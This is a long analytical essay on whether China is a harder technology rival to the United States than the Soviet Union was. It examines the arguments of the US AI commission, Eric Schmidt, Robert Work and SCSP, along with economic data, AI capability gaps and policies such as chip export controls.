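# China as a Technology Rival Compared with the Soviet Union: The Argument of the US AI Commission and Eric Schmidt

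## What the commission, Schmidt and SCSP said about China

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a 15-member body that Congress had created in 2018, reported to Congress and the President that China could overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI) within a decade. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Before the report came out, both men separately compared China with the Soviet Union and judged China the stronger rival in at least some respects. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization that grew out of the commission, has since continued the argument. Summaries of these statements tend to merge three claims from different documents, and two of those claims contradict each other.

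### The commission and its successor

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 directed the commission to recommend ways of advancing AI and related technologies for the country's security and defense needs. It also listed topics to examine, which NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report repeats. They include national competitiveness and the means to sustain technological advantage, so rivalry was part of the commission's task from the start.

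Congress and the executive branch nominated the commissioners, a mix of technologists, executives, academics and security officials. Several came from companies with a large stake in AI. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who was about to take over Amazon; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. Horvitz and Moore abstained on the chapters about the foundations of future defense and accelerating AI innovation because of perceived conflicts of interest. The commission otherwise approved the 756-page report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

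The report has two parts. "Defending America in the AI Era" covers threats, warfare, intelligence work and the government's use of AI. "Winning the Technology Competition" covers talent, research funding, chips, intellectual property, technology protection and allies, and it contains most of the argument about China.

SCSP began in 2021, according to its *Offset-X Evolved* (2025). Schmidt chairs its board, Work sits on it, and Ylli Bajraktari is chief executive. In SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), Schmidt and Bajraktari write that the project grew from NSCAI "intellectually and organizationally" and that its leaders had worked on the commission. NSCAI operated under a statute, and 15 nominated commissioners had to agree on its text, whereas SCSP is privately funded and its staff wrote the 2022 report.

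### Three claims that summaries merge

In the executive summary of its *Final Report*, NSCAI writes that "For the first time since World War II, America's technological predominance" is under threat. The commissioners call this predominance the backbone of the country's economic and military power, and they mean a lead across technology as a whole. They then make a narrower forecast that China has the might, talent and ambition to take the lead in AI from the United States within ten years, "if current trends do not change." Neither statement compares China with the Soviet Union.

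The position is often shortened to the claim that China is the first peer technology rival the United States has faced since the Soviet Union. Although this resembles the commission's sentence, with the Soviet Union in place of the world war, it changes the meaning by treating the Soviet Union as a peer technology rival. The commission's wording implies that it was not one.

On January 29, 2020, thirteen months before the commission's final report, Schmidt told the House science committee that "China poses a larger economic challenge than the Soviet Union did" (Schmidt 2020, *Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*). This is a narrower version of the claim that China is a harder rival than the Soviet Union was, because it concerns only economic weight. Schmidt supported it with a remark by the historian Niall Ferguson that the Soviet Union, unlike China, could never draw on a dynamic private sector.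 The testimony contains no similar claim about military or ideological danger. Schmidt also told the committee that talk of an arms race was "too simplistic", that the competition was not zero-sum, and that Americans should work with Chinese researchers as well as compete with them. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the commission.

Work had gone further the year before in *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), a paper written with Greg Grant for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper argues that China has been pursuing its own version of an "offset strategy", the use of better technology to make up for an opponent's greater numbers, and that China's version is aimed at America's technological advantage. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) describes Work as a primary architect of the Third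 Offset, the Pentagon's most recent attempt at such a strategy. Work and Grant write that the Soviets never managed to match American technological superiority, and that "the same may not be true for China." They also stress the size of China's economy, so the paper amounts to a claim that China is the harder rival in both wealth and technology. The claim about technology is a tentative warning about where China is heading, and the paper puts full Chinese superiority in a later phase that Chinese planners are still working toward.

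### Why two of the claims conflict

The commission said that in 2021 America's technological lead was under threat for the first time since World War II. This and the claim that China is the first peer competitor "since" the Soviet Union cannot both be true if a peer is a rival that roughly matches the United States across the board. If the Soviet Union was a peer in that sense, America's overall lead was already in doubt at some point during the Cold War, and the threat in 2021 was not the first. If the commission was right, the Soviet Union never matched the United States overall, so China cannot be the first peer since the Soviets.

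Work and Grant's paper supports the commission's position. If the Soviets never matched American technology, the United States had no technology peer before China. Work, the commission's vice chair, published the paper two years before the commission's report, and it contradicts the popular summary of that report, which treats the Soviet Union as an earlier peer.

The summary can be defended if "peer" means a peer in a particular field, as the Soviet Union clearly was. According to the CNAS paper, by the early 1970s its nuclear arsenal was as powerful as the American one, and it had added thousands of tanks, aircraft and artillery pieces equal in quality to NATO's. (This seems to conflict with the line about never matching American technology, unless that line refers to technology overall.) But the Soviets were behind in the electronics that would shape the next generation of weapons. In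 1982 the Pentagon tested Assault Breaker, a system that linked airborne radar, a ground station for processing data, and missiles carrying guided anti-tank weapons. The Soviet General Staff concluded that a new military-technical revolution had started in the United States.

### Sputnik as a test

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 is the best test of the distinction, because many Americans then thought they had lost their lead. A passage from the time, republished by CSBA, a Washington defense think tank, describes American scientific, economic and military potential as "at the very least equaled and perhaps surpassed" by a country that had been insignificant in science two decades earlier. Congress responded within a year with the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which authorized 1,000 fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in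 each of the next three. President Eisenhower thought the public was overreacting and had never regarded the satellite program as a race, but he still agreed to more defense spending than he thought necessary.

The commission's history is wrong if "under threat" means that well-placed people believed the United States was losing its lead, because such people already believed that in 1957. Sputnik does not refute the claim if the phrase means that a rival actually had the capacity to match the United States across technology as a whole. It showed that the Soviet Union was ahead in launching satellites, but gave no evidence about Soviet computing or consumer industry.

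The second reading is more charitable and probably the one the commissioners intended, but it raises the standard of proof for China too. A Chinese lead in AI would not end American predominance, any more than a Soviet lead in orbit did, unless leadership in AI also brought leadership in other technologies. The commissioners argue that AI is central to the other emerging technologies. But they also concede that leadership in AI is "necessary but not sufficient" for overall technological leadership, and they list seven other fields that the United States would have to win, from microelectronics to energy storage. In 2021 the threat to predominance was therefore a projection across many fields, and the report's direct evidence of Chinese parity came mostly from AI.

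### Where the Soviet Union appears in the commission's texts

The statement that China is the first peer technology rival since the Soviet Union does not appear in the report's executive summary, preface, or letter from the chair and vice chair, or in the commission's published summary of chapter 9, which covers strategy toward China. None of these texts mentions the Soviet Union or the Cold War. The closest reference is the executive summary's proposal for a "National Defense Education Act II", a name that recalls the law passed after Sputnik.

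The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) contrasts US-China competition with the space race, in which Soviets and Americans worked "in parallel lanes." The two Cold War research systems had little to do with each other, and the two economies hardly traded. American and Chinese researchers, by comparison, work on joint projects. Talent moves between the two countries, mostly from China to the United States, and their companies share supply chains and markets. The *Draft Final Report* argues that the rivalry with China therefore has a different structure, which makes the Cold War an awkward guide to conducting it. The passage leaves open whether China or the Soviet Union is the stronger rival.

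The commissioners are even more wary of precedent in the executive summary. They open it by warning that "no comfortable historical reference" conveys what AI will do to national security. They say that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, and that the race for supremacy in it is unlike the race to the moon. They find even electricity a poor comparison, though they then quote Thomas Edison on it. Most of this concerns AI as a technology rather than China. But the moon race was a contest between two states, so in rejecting that comparison the commissioners also reject the obvious Cold War parallel for a technology race.

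The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* finds "a distinct Cold War character" in the commission's draft because the draft treats AI as the factor that will decide future conflicts, much as strategists once treated nuclear missiles. That is a fair reading of how high the commissioners set the stakes, but it concerns tone and emphasis, and does not show that the commission ranked China against the Soviet Union.

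### From "AI peer" to "technology peer"

The commission called China a peer specifically in AI. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work describe China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications." The commission had been slightly more cautious in the introduction to the January draft, where it claimed parity only in "some areas of research and applications." The footnote to that sentence cites an essay that Schmidt had written with the political scientist Graham Allison the previous August, so the commission based its claim of parity partly on its own chair's opinion.

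Elsewhere the commissioners put China behind the United States. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI's summary of chapter 9, accepts that the leading indexes of AI development generally place the United States ahead, but adds that the gap is closing quickly and that China has "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United States in the coming decade. The executive summary urges the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, which implies that China was then behind, though the commissioners also worried that the most advanced chips came from factories in Asia. Together, these passages describe a country level with the United States in many parts of AI, ahead in a few, behind in AI as a whole, and further behind in AI hardware.

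Eighteen months later SCSP dropped the qualifier. In the preface to its 2022 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari call China the chief ideological opponent of the United States, its largest economic competitor, its "technology peer", its most capable military challenger and its most powerful geopolitical rival for the foreseeable future. Four of these descriptions rank China first among America's present rivals, while "technology peer" puts it level with the United States without naming a field. Read literally, that goes well beyond the statement Schmidt and Work signed in 2021, which claimed parity only in many areas of AI.

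The same report opens with a letter from Henry Kissinger, who recalls that the United States of the 1950s faced "an ideological competitor striving for nuclear parity." Kissinger's phrase is the more exact of the two because it specifies nuclear weapons and shows that the Soviets had not yet caught up. SCSP's five-part description does not mention the Soviet Union. Readers can easily infer the comparison, since no one would have called the Soviet Union America's largest economic competitor, but the case that China is the harder rival still rests on Schmidt's testimony and on Work and Grant's paper.

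## Is China a harder rival than the Soviet Union was?

The argument that China is a harder rival than the Soviet Union was has four premises. China's economy is larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy ever was. China has a dynamic private sector, which the Soviet Union lacked. It trades so much with the United States and its allies that cutting those ties would be expensive. Its technology is strong across many civilian industries, while Soviet technology was strong mostly in rockets and nuclear arms. All four premises concern wealth and technology. They don't cover alliances or nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had more of both than China has today.

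### Economic size

Work and Grant's CNAS paper puts Soviet GDP at its height at roughly 40 percent of US GDP, and China's at roughly 63 percent in 2017. The two figures were probably calculated differently. The Chinese figure comes from the World Bank and uses market exchange rates. The Soviet government set the ruble's official rate by decree, so economists had to compare prices directly to estimate Soviet output in dollars. This method, called purchasing power parity (PPP), corrects for the lower cost of many goods and services in poorer countries.

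On World Bank figures for 2024, China's economy was about 64 percent as large as America's at market exchange rates and about 130 percent as large at purchasing power parity (PPP). Comparing both rivals with the United States at PPP supports Work and Grant's argument more strongly than their own numbers do, because China's economy is about three times as large relative to America's as the Soviet economy was. PPP better measures what Beijing can spend on soldiers, engineers and shipyards, which it pays for at Chinese prices, while market rates are better for what it must buy abroad, such as chipmaking machines.

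At market exchange rates, China's GDP has barely gained on that of the United States since 2017. It rose to about three-quarters of US GDP in 2021 and then fell back, partly because Chinese growth slowed and partly because of American inflation and a strong dollar. Work and Grant thought China was on track to have the largest GDP by 2030, which now looks very unlikely. Schmidt expected China to overtake the United States sometime after 2030, which is also in doubt.

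Work and Grant also appeal to history. They write that since about 1885 the United States has never faced a competitor, or group of competitors, with a combined GDP larger than its own, but a caption lowers the threshold to 40 percent of US GDP. The caption is slightly wrong according to the long-run PPP estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Germany's economy was about 46 percent the size of America's in 1913 and Britain's was about 43 percent, while the Soviet Union's was about 44 percent in the mid-1970s. The claim in the text is better supported, since even Germany, Italy and Japan together produced only about four-fifths as much as the United States in 1938.

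The Soviet figure is uncertain. The CIA put Soviet output at around half of the American level into the 1980s, but many economists later judged that much too high, in part because Soviet factories made so many goods that nobody would have chosen to buy. A lower Soviet figure would widen China's margin over the Soviet Union. But the dispute is also a reason to be wary of estimates of a rival's economy, and economists have long doubted China's official growth rates. They have a check that they lacked in the Soviet case, since China sells a great deal of what it makes on world markets.

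The political scientist Michael Beckley objects to using GDP at all. In *The Power of Nations* (2018) he argues that gross output flatters poor countries with large populations, because they spend so much of it on feeding, housing and policing their own people. Only what remains is available for competing with other states. China in the nineteenth century had a larger economy than Britain and still lost the Opium Wars. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head. His formula gives these results when applied to the figures above, with the United States set at 100:

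| | GDP | GDP per head | Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, mid-1970s (PPP) | 44 | 38 | 17 |
| China, 2024 (PPP) | 130 | 31 | 40 |
| China, 2024 (market rates) | 64 | 15 | 10 |

At PPP, China drops from well above the United States to well below it, but its score is still more than twice the Soviet Union's. At market rates China falls below the Soviet Union, but the comparison is unfair because the Soviet figure uses PPP. Beckley's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that China matches the United States, but little reason to rank it below the Soviet Union.

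A 2022 SCSP report says China's window of opportunity will close quickly after the 2020s as its demographic and economic trends worsen, "unless technology provides an escape ramp." SCSP infers that Chinese leaders may take more risks before 2030. If this forecast is right, China is more dangerous in the short run but will be a less formidable rival later. Its worsening trends would also weaken the contrast with the Soviet Union, whose failure Work and Grant attribute to unsustainable economic contradictions.

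### The private sector

Schmidt borrowed his point about private enterprise from a December 2019 *New York Times* article by Niall Ferguson. In the Soviet Union, ministries set output targets and the military had first claim on the best engineers and materials. A factory manager gained little by inventing a product that civilians wanted. Chinese companies compete for customers and investors, and the state can then use what they develop. Beijing calls this military-civil fusion. Schmidt returned to it at a February 2021 hearing, where he said that information presumably flows back and forth between Chinese companies and the military, unlike in the United States (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security*, 2022).

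AI offers good evidence that China is the harder rival. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release (CAISI, 2025). It also found that more Chinese companies were building models among the country's best. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens in China. That comparison holds the Americans to a higher standard, because it counts any Chinese company strong enough to affect the economics of AI. But China does have a field of competing firms in which the failure of one does little harm to the rest, and the Soviet Union never had that.

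These firms are still small beside their American rivals. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, although investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion and counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

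One objection is that Chinese companies are private only as long as the Communist Party allows it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, and a long crackdown on technology firms followed. This surely discouraged some investment, but the sector could still produce new competitors. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023, after the worst of the crackdown.

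Schmidt and SCSP are less clear about why China's combination of party and market should worry Americans. Schmidt (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, called the private sector "America's great strength" but added that large technology firms could not be expected to compete with China's resources. SCSP cites nearly $250 billion in Chinese industrial policy spending in 2019 and writes that a determined rival had out-organized the United States. But the preface to the same report criticizes a long history of "misguided anxiety" about whether a free society can compete with central planning. The Soviet record suggests that planning alone is little cause for worry, and the United States relies more on markets than China does. The combination therefore makes China a harder rival only if it provides something that neither system provides alone. China's lead in batteries, which came from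 heavy subsidies and fierce competition among manufacturers, suggests that it does in some industries.

### Trade and leverage

The American and Soviet economies traded so little that the United States could restrict technology sales to the Soviet Union at little cost to itself. Schmidt warned in 2020 that unwinding the connections with China, from supply chains to research, would have costs for the American economy and perhaps unforeseen consequences. He also told the Senate committee that the commission had looked at the key papers in AI and found that Chinese researchers were the largest foreign group among the authors. Expelling them, he said, would damage American leadership in the field.

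Each country can also hurt the other by withholding goods. The United States and its allies control much of the design of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. China dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. General Herbert Carlisle, who then led a defense industry association, told the same hearing that the United States had already fallen behind in rare earths and depended on others for them. Senator Tom Cotton asked Schmidt how far American technology companies relied on Chinese suppliers for such materials. Schmidt instead pointed to Taiwan's chips and said he was not aware of dependencies on mainland China, though there might be some.

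Carlisle's worry turned out to be more urgent. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, and within weeks some carmakers had stopped production lines for lack of parts. The Soviet Union had never been able to put that kind of pressure on American industry. By November China and the United States had each suspended some of their restrictions.

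SCSP's 2022 report describes a worse scenario, in which Beijing cuts off both rare earths and the leading-edge chips made in Taiwan. Taiwan then made 92 percent of the world's leading-edge chips. China can withhold rare earths by issuing a regulation, but it would have to seize or blockade Taiwan to withhold the chips.

Other countries also have leverage over China, because it needs foreign customers and chipmaking tools far more than the Soviet Union did. This dependence gives its government more reason to avoid a complete break. China's integration into the world economy therefore makes it harder to isolate but does not make it a stronger rival, and may make it more cautious.

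### The technology base

The Soviet Union lagged in electronics partly because it decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of continuing with its own designs. By the time Soviet factories had mastered a copied machine, American companies were selling its successor. The Soviet Union also had no large consumer market for electronics, so its chipmakers never had the sales volume that helped American and Japanese firms learn to make chips cheaply and well.

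China's strengths extend well beyond weapons. SCSP's 2022 scorecard put China ahead of the United States in 5G networks, commercial drones, lithium battery production and offensive hypersonic weapons. It gave the United States a small lead in AI and modest leads, which SCSP thought could flip, in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space technology and cloud computing. SCSP called these initial assessments and acknowledged that other analysts disagreed. Still, three of the four Chinese leads are in products that companies sell in large numbers to civilian customers, and the Soviet Union had no comparable set of leads.

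China has a milder form of the Soviet weakness in advanced chips. It trails in making the most advanced ones, but produces older chips in enormous quantities. The United States is also in a weaker position than it was in the Cold War, because it depends on Asian chip factories. Carlisle told the senators that China could put state-of-the-art components into its weapons very quickly, while some American systems were two generations behind.

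Work and Grant base their warning about technology largely on the speed of China's military progress. In 1996, when the United States sent two carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan, Chinese forces could not track them. Between then and 2015, Chinese defense spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms, or about 11 percent a year. This progress is impressive, but much of it was catching up, and the first of the five Chinese lines of effort that Work and Grant describe is espionage combined with civil-military fusion. The Soviet Union also caught up quickly where it could copy. Taking the lead in a new field is a harder test, and Schmidt and the commission chose AI as that field.

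### The forecasts and the AI gap in 2026

In January 2020 Schmidt cited the Global AI Index, a ranking by the news company Tortoise Media based on 150 indicators. The United States scored almost twice as high as China, but the index projected that China would overtake it in five to ten years, which Schmidt thought was "about right." In February 2021 he told the Senate committee that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or ten." Graham Allison, his co-author on the essay the commission cited, has gone further, describing China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI, meaning a match in both commercial and national security uses.

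The early end of Schmidt's forecast has passed without China taking the lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of that index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI reached a similar figure in spring 2026 when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solve which tasks. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months.

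The detailed scores help explain the disagreement. On a set of mathematics contest problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The two models were 460 points apart in CAISI's overall ratings. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time.

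Stanford's 2026 index, as Caixin Global summarizes it, found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. Stanford had already measured a smaller gap in April, so the two figures probably come from different tests. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of several months, especially on tests where the leading models all score close to full marks.

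The case for parity grew stronger in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. One independent ranking placed it behind only the two newest American models. Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking, which has direct military uses. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 other software flaws, the leading models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These results cover only one field, but they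 count against the "full-spectrum" part of Allison's description.

It is less certain whether the gap is closing. According to NDTV, Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls.

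These later measurements suggest that Schmidt's 2021 estimate of a one- or two-year American lead was, if anything, too long. SCSP's description of a "small lead" has held up well. The forecast that China will overtake the United States has until 2030 to come true, but the evidence so far shows China following closely without passing. If the forecast fails, that would not entirely discredit the commission's version, which assumed that trends would not change. Washington changed one of them in 2022 by restricting chip sales to China.

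### Allies and nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance that covered most of Eastern Europe. China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea. At the 2021 hearing, Senator Tim Kaine said that alliances were an area where the United States still had a significant advantage, and that other countries recognized China's approach as mercantile. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in his written statement that China has 1.4 billion people, but that the United States, its NATO and Five Eyes intelligence partners, Japan and South Korea together have more than 1.1 billion, which removes most of China's advantage in market size and data.

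The Soviet bloc was a burden as well as an asset to Moscow, which sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to hold it together. Moscow also had a hostile China on its border. Work and Grant note that China was in effect a strategic partner of the United States for the last two decades of the Cold War. China today has no such enemy to its north, and in 2022 it declared a "no limits" friendship with Russia. It is therefore less isolated than its lack of formal allies suggests.

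The Soviet Union's clearest advantage over China was in nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it had over 30,000 warheads, more than the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 at the start of 2025, against roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile. China is adding warheads quickly and could already destroy many American cities, but its arsenal does not match America's. American planners in the Cold War worried about nuclear strength more than any other kind of power, and by that standard the Soviet Union was the harder rival.

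## The policies drawn from the comparison

NSCAI's main texts hardly mention the Soviet Union, but several of its recommendations copy institutions and programs that the United States created to compete with the Soviets. Others depart from Cold War practice because China trades and does research with the United States on a scale the Soviet Union never did. Chip policy combines both approaches, and the US government has gone further beyond the commission's advice on chips than in any other area.

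### Recommendations borrowed from the Cold War

The commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House. Schmidt and Work likened it to the National Security Council, which the United States created to deal with the postwar world. The vice president would chair the council, which would settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific goals and write a national technology strategy every year. Several White House offices already did parts of this work, but none had authority over the others. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation Blueprint for Action* included a draft executive order, so a president could have created the council without waiting for Congress.

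The proposed National Defense Education Act II would pay for better schooling, job retraining and thousands of university fellowships in fields that matter to AI. The commissioners also wanted a new agency, the National Technology Foundation, to help move research from the laboratory into products. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation Blueprint for Action* (2021) begins the case for it with Sputnik, after which Congress put large sums into the National Science Foundation. The new agency's budget would reach $20 billion a year by fiscal 2026.

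Federal spending on non-defense AI research was about $1 billion in fiscal 2020. The commissioners wanted Congress to double it every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. They also asked for $8 billion a year for defense AI research by 2025, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. Together these probably make up the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment." The two men expected hundreds of billions more in federal spending, and pointed to the $10 billion that President Eisenhower and a Democratic Congress committed to interstate highways in 1956. (The precedent was larger than they said, since the 1956 law authorized about $25 billion.)

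The historical argument for this spending rests on figures Schmidt gave the House science committee in 2020. Federal spending on research and development (R&D) was 0.72 percent of GDP in 1953, 1.3 percent in 1957, the year of Sputnik, and 1.86 percent at its peak in 1964. By 2017 it had fallen to 0.61 percent. These figures agree with the official NSF series, *National Patterns of R&D Resources*. A footnote in chapter 9 of NSCAI's report puts the peak "above 2%" in the 1970s, which is wrong about both the level and the decade. The commission may have used the figure for total American R&D, public and private, which did exceed 2 percent of GDP in those years.

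Schmidt's figures also weaken the usual story that Sputnik set off the boom in federal R&D spending, since about half of the rise between 1953 and 1964 came before the satellite went up. More than four-fifths of federal R&D money in 1964 went to defense and space, so most of the boom paid for missiles and the moon program. NSCAI's goal for all federal R&D was more modest, at least 1 percent of GDP, which is less than the government was already spending in 1957 and about what it spent around 1990.

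### Departures from the Cold War

The commissioners thought a general break with China would hurt Americans, so they proposed "targeted disentanglement", or cutting technology ties only in chosen sectors. They applied the same reasoning to research. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* says that the United States doesn't need to sever most of its research ties with China, and that 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese students who earn American doctorates stay in the country. The commissioners wanted stricter visa checks for researchers linked to foreign military and intelligence institutions, which would not affect most Chinese students.

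NSCAI also proposed a regular, high-level science and technology dialogue with Beijing, led by the State Department. The two governments would work together on problems such as climate change and disease, and air their complaints about each other's use of technology. The commissioners wanted the dialogue to start exchanges of personnel and data for particular research projects, with equal access for both sides. A second dialogue would cover AI weapons and the risk of accidental escalation. The commissioners kept it separate so that quarrels in the wider relationship would not stop talks about avoiding war.

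These proposals have some precedent in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1972 and negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades. But they had few ties and were building new ones, while NSCAI had to decide which of the many existing ties with China to cut.

The commissioners also insist that they are not asking for a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or Chinese-style military-civil fusion. They needed to say so because the same chapter calls for a "government-led" technology strategy, and Schmidt and Work say this is no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy." The disclaimer is mostly fair, since under NSCAI's plan the government would pay for research, training and some factories, but companies would still decide what to make. The United States ran its technology policy in much the same way during the Cold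 War.

### Chips

Chip policy is difficult because each side depends on the other. American companies design the best chips and want to sell them in China, but they rely on factories in Taiwan to make them. Schmidt and Work asked for "perhaps $35 billion" in federal money and incentives to revive production in the United States. The commission set a goal of leading China by two generations. A generation is a new manufacturing process that fits more transistors into the same space, and one arrives every two or three years.

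Investment at home could not guarantee that lead if China caught up quickly, so the commission also looked for ways to slow China down. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) rejects controls on AI algorithms because they are too widely available to restrict. It also warns that sweeping controls on general-use chips could hurt American chip companies enough to leave the country worse off. It instead recommends controls on the machines that make chips, especially lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML and Japan's Nikon make an older type, argon fluoride immersion, that can still produce fairly advanced chips.

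NSCAI wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to deny, by default, licenses to export both types of chipmaking machine to China. Withholding one machine prevents years of chip production and costs American chip designers little. The commissioners proposed much weaker rules for the AI chips themselves. American companies would certify that Chinese buyers were not using high-end chips for mass surveillance or similar abuses, and would report their sales. The commissioners admitted that such rules don't stop a determined adversary from getting the technology.

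The controls on chipmaking machines had a Cold War precedent. From around 1950, the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The committee depended on every member's cooperation, but in the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold Moscow equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The United States needs its allies even more in chipmaking. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

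### SCSP's models and its warning

SCSP has been more open about drawing on the Cold War. Its 2022 report describes the Rockefeller Special Studies Project, which Kissinger directed in the 1950s, as "a nearly perfect model" for its level of ambition. The Rockefeller project brought together people from industry, universities and government to set out a national agenda. Its best-known study appeared in January 1958, three months after Sputnik, and called for large increases in defense spending.

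SCSP chose a more combative model, NSC-68, for its 2024 strategy. A committee under the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote the top secret paper for President Truman in 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China. It described a world split between two irreconcilable ideologies and called for a military buildup and worldwide containment of the Soviet Union. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later said the aim was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into making a decision and carrying it out.

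SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024) follows the original closely. Nitze's committee weighed four courses of action: continuing existing policy, isolation, war, and a rapid buildup of the free world's political, economic and military strength. SCSP drops war and keeps the other three. It prefers to mobilize the free world's "technological, economic, and military strength", replacing political strength with technological. SCSP also calls China "the most formidable competitor the United States has ever faced", which states the comparison more plainly than anything in its 2022 report. But it also describes China as deeply flawed, with a property crisis, a shrinking population and an economy that may never become the world's largest.

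Yet in 2022 SCSP had warned that the United States "cannot rerun the Cold War playbook" and hope it works, because innovation had changed. The government, industry and universities once developed new technology together, and the government had a strong position because it paid for so much of the research. Its share of funding has since fallen, and venture capital has taken over part of its role. The warning is about how the country produces technology, so it fits well enough with the Rockefeller model, from which SCSP mainly took a way of organizing a study.

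SCSP says NSC-68 set out the strategy that guided American policy for the rest of the Cold War, which makes it close to a playbook. SCSP's 2024 strategy borrows much of NSC-68's substance as well as its format, including two opposed camps, mobilization, and the demand that states trying to weaken the world order be "decisively contained." The United States lost little trade by containing the Soviet Union. SCSP concedes that replacing Chinese goods without closer trade with allies could raise prices and slow growth, so it proposes closer economic ties among allies. This is a sensible answer, but SCSP could not take it from NSC-68, because Nitze's committee never faced the problem.

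### Offset-X

SCSP's defense plan, Offset-X, takes its name from the offset strategies of the Cold War. The 2022 version called for the military to work in small, dispersed units linked by networks, pair people with machines, keep a lead in software, and make its communications and supplies harder to disrupt. SCSP rebuilt the plan in September 2025 around sensors, AI and autonomous weapons. The revised version argues that competition has given way to an "Era of Confrontation", in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea use coercion short of open war. It proposes setting aside at least 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget for innovation and creating a command for digital warfare.

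SCSP argues that an offset strategy, "like its successful Cold War predecessors", would spare the United States an exhausting commitment of resources. The first offset, in the 1950s, relied on American superiority in nuclear weapons. The second, in the 1970s and 1980s, relied on electronics, precision weapons and stealth aircraft that the Soviet Union could not match for many years. In the letter that opens the 2025 update, Schmidt and Bajraktari write that many innovations no longer give a lasting advantage, and that drones and the industry behind them are becoming the measure of a country's strength in a long war. The update names China as the leading producer and exporter of drones. An offset against China would therefore need constant renewal and mass production, which comes close to the contest of numbers an offset is supposed to avoid. SCSP partly accepts this, since it tells the Pentagon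 to think more about production than about stockpiles.

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The program had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

### What the government adopted, changed and dropped

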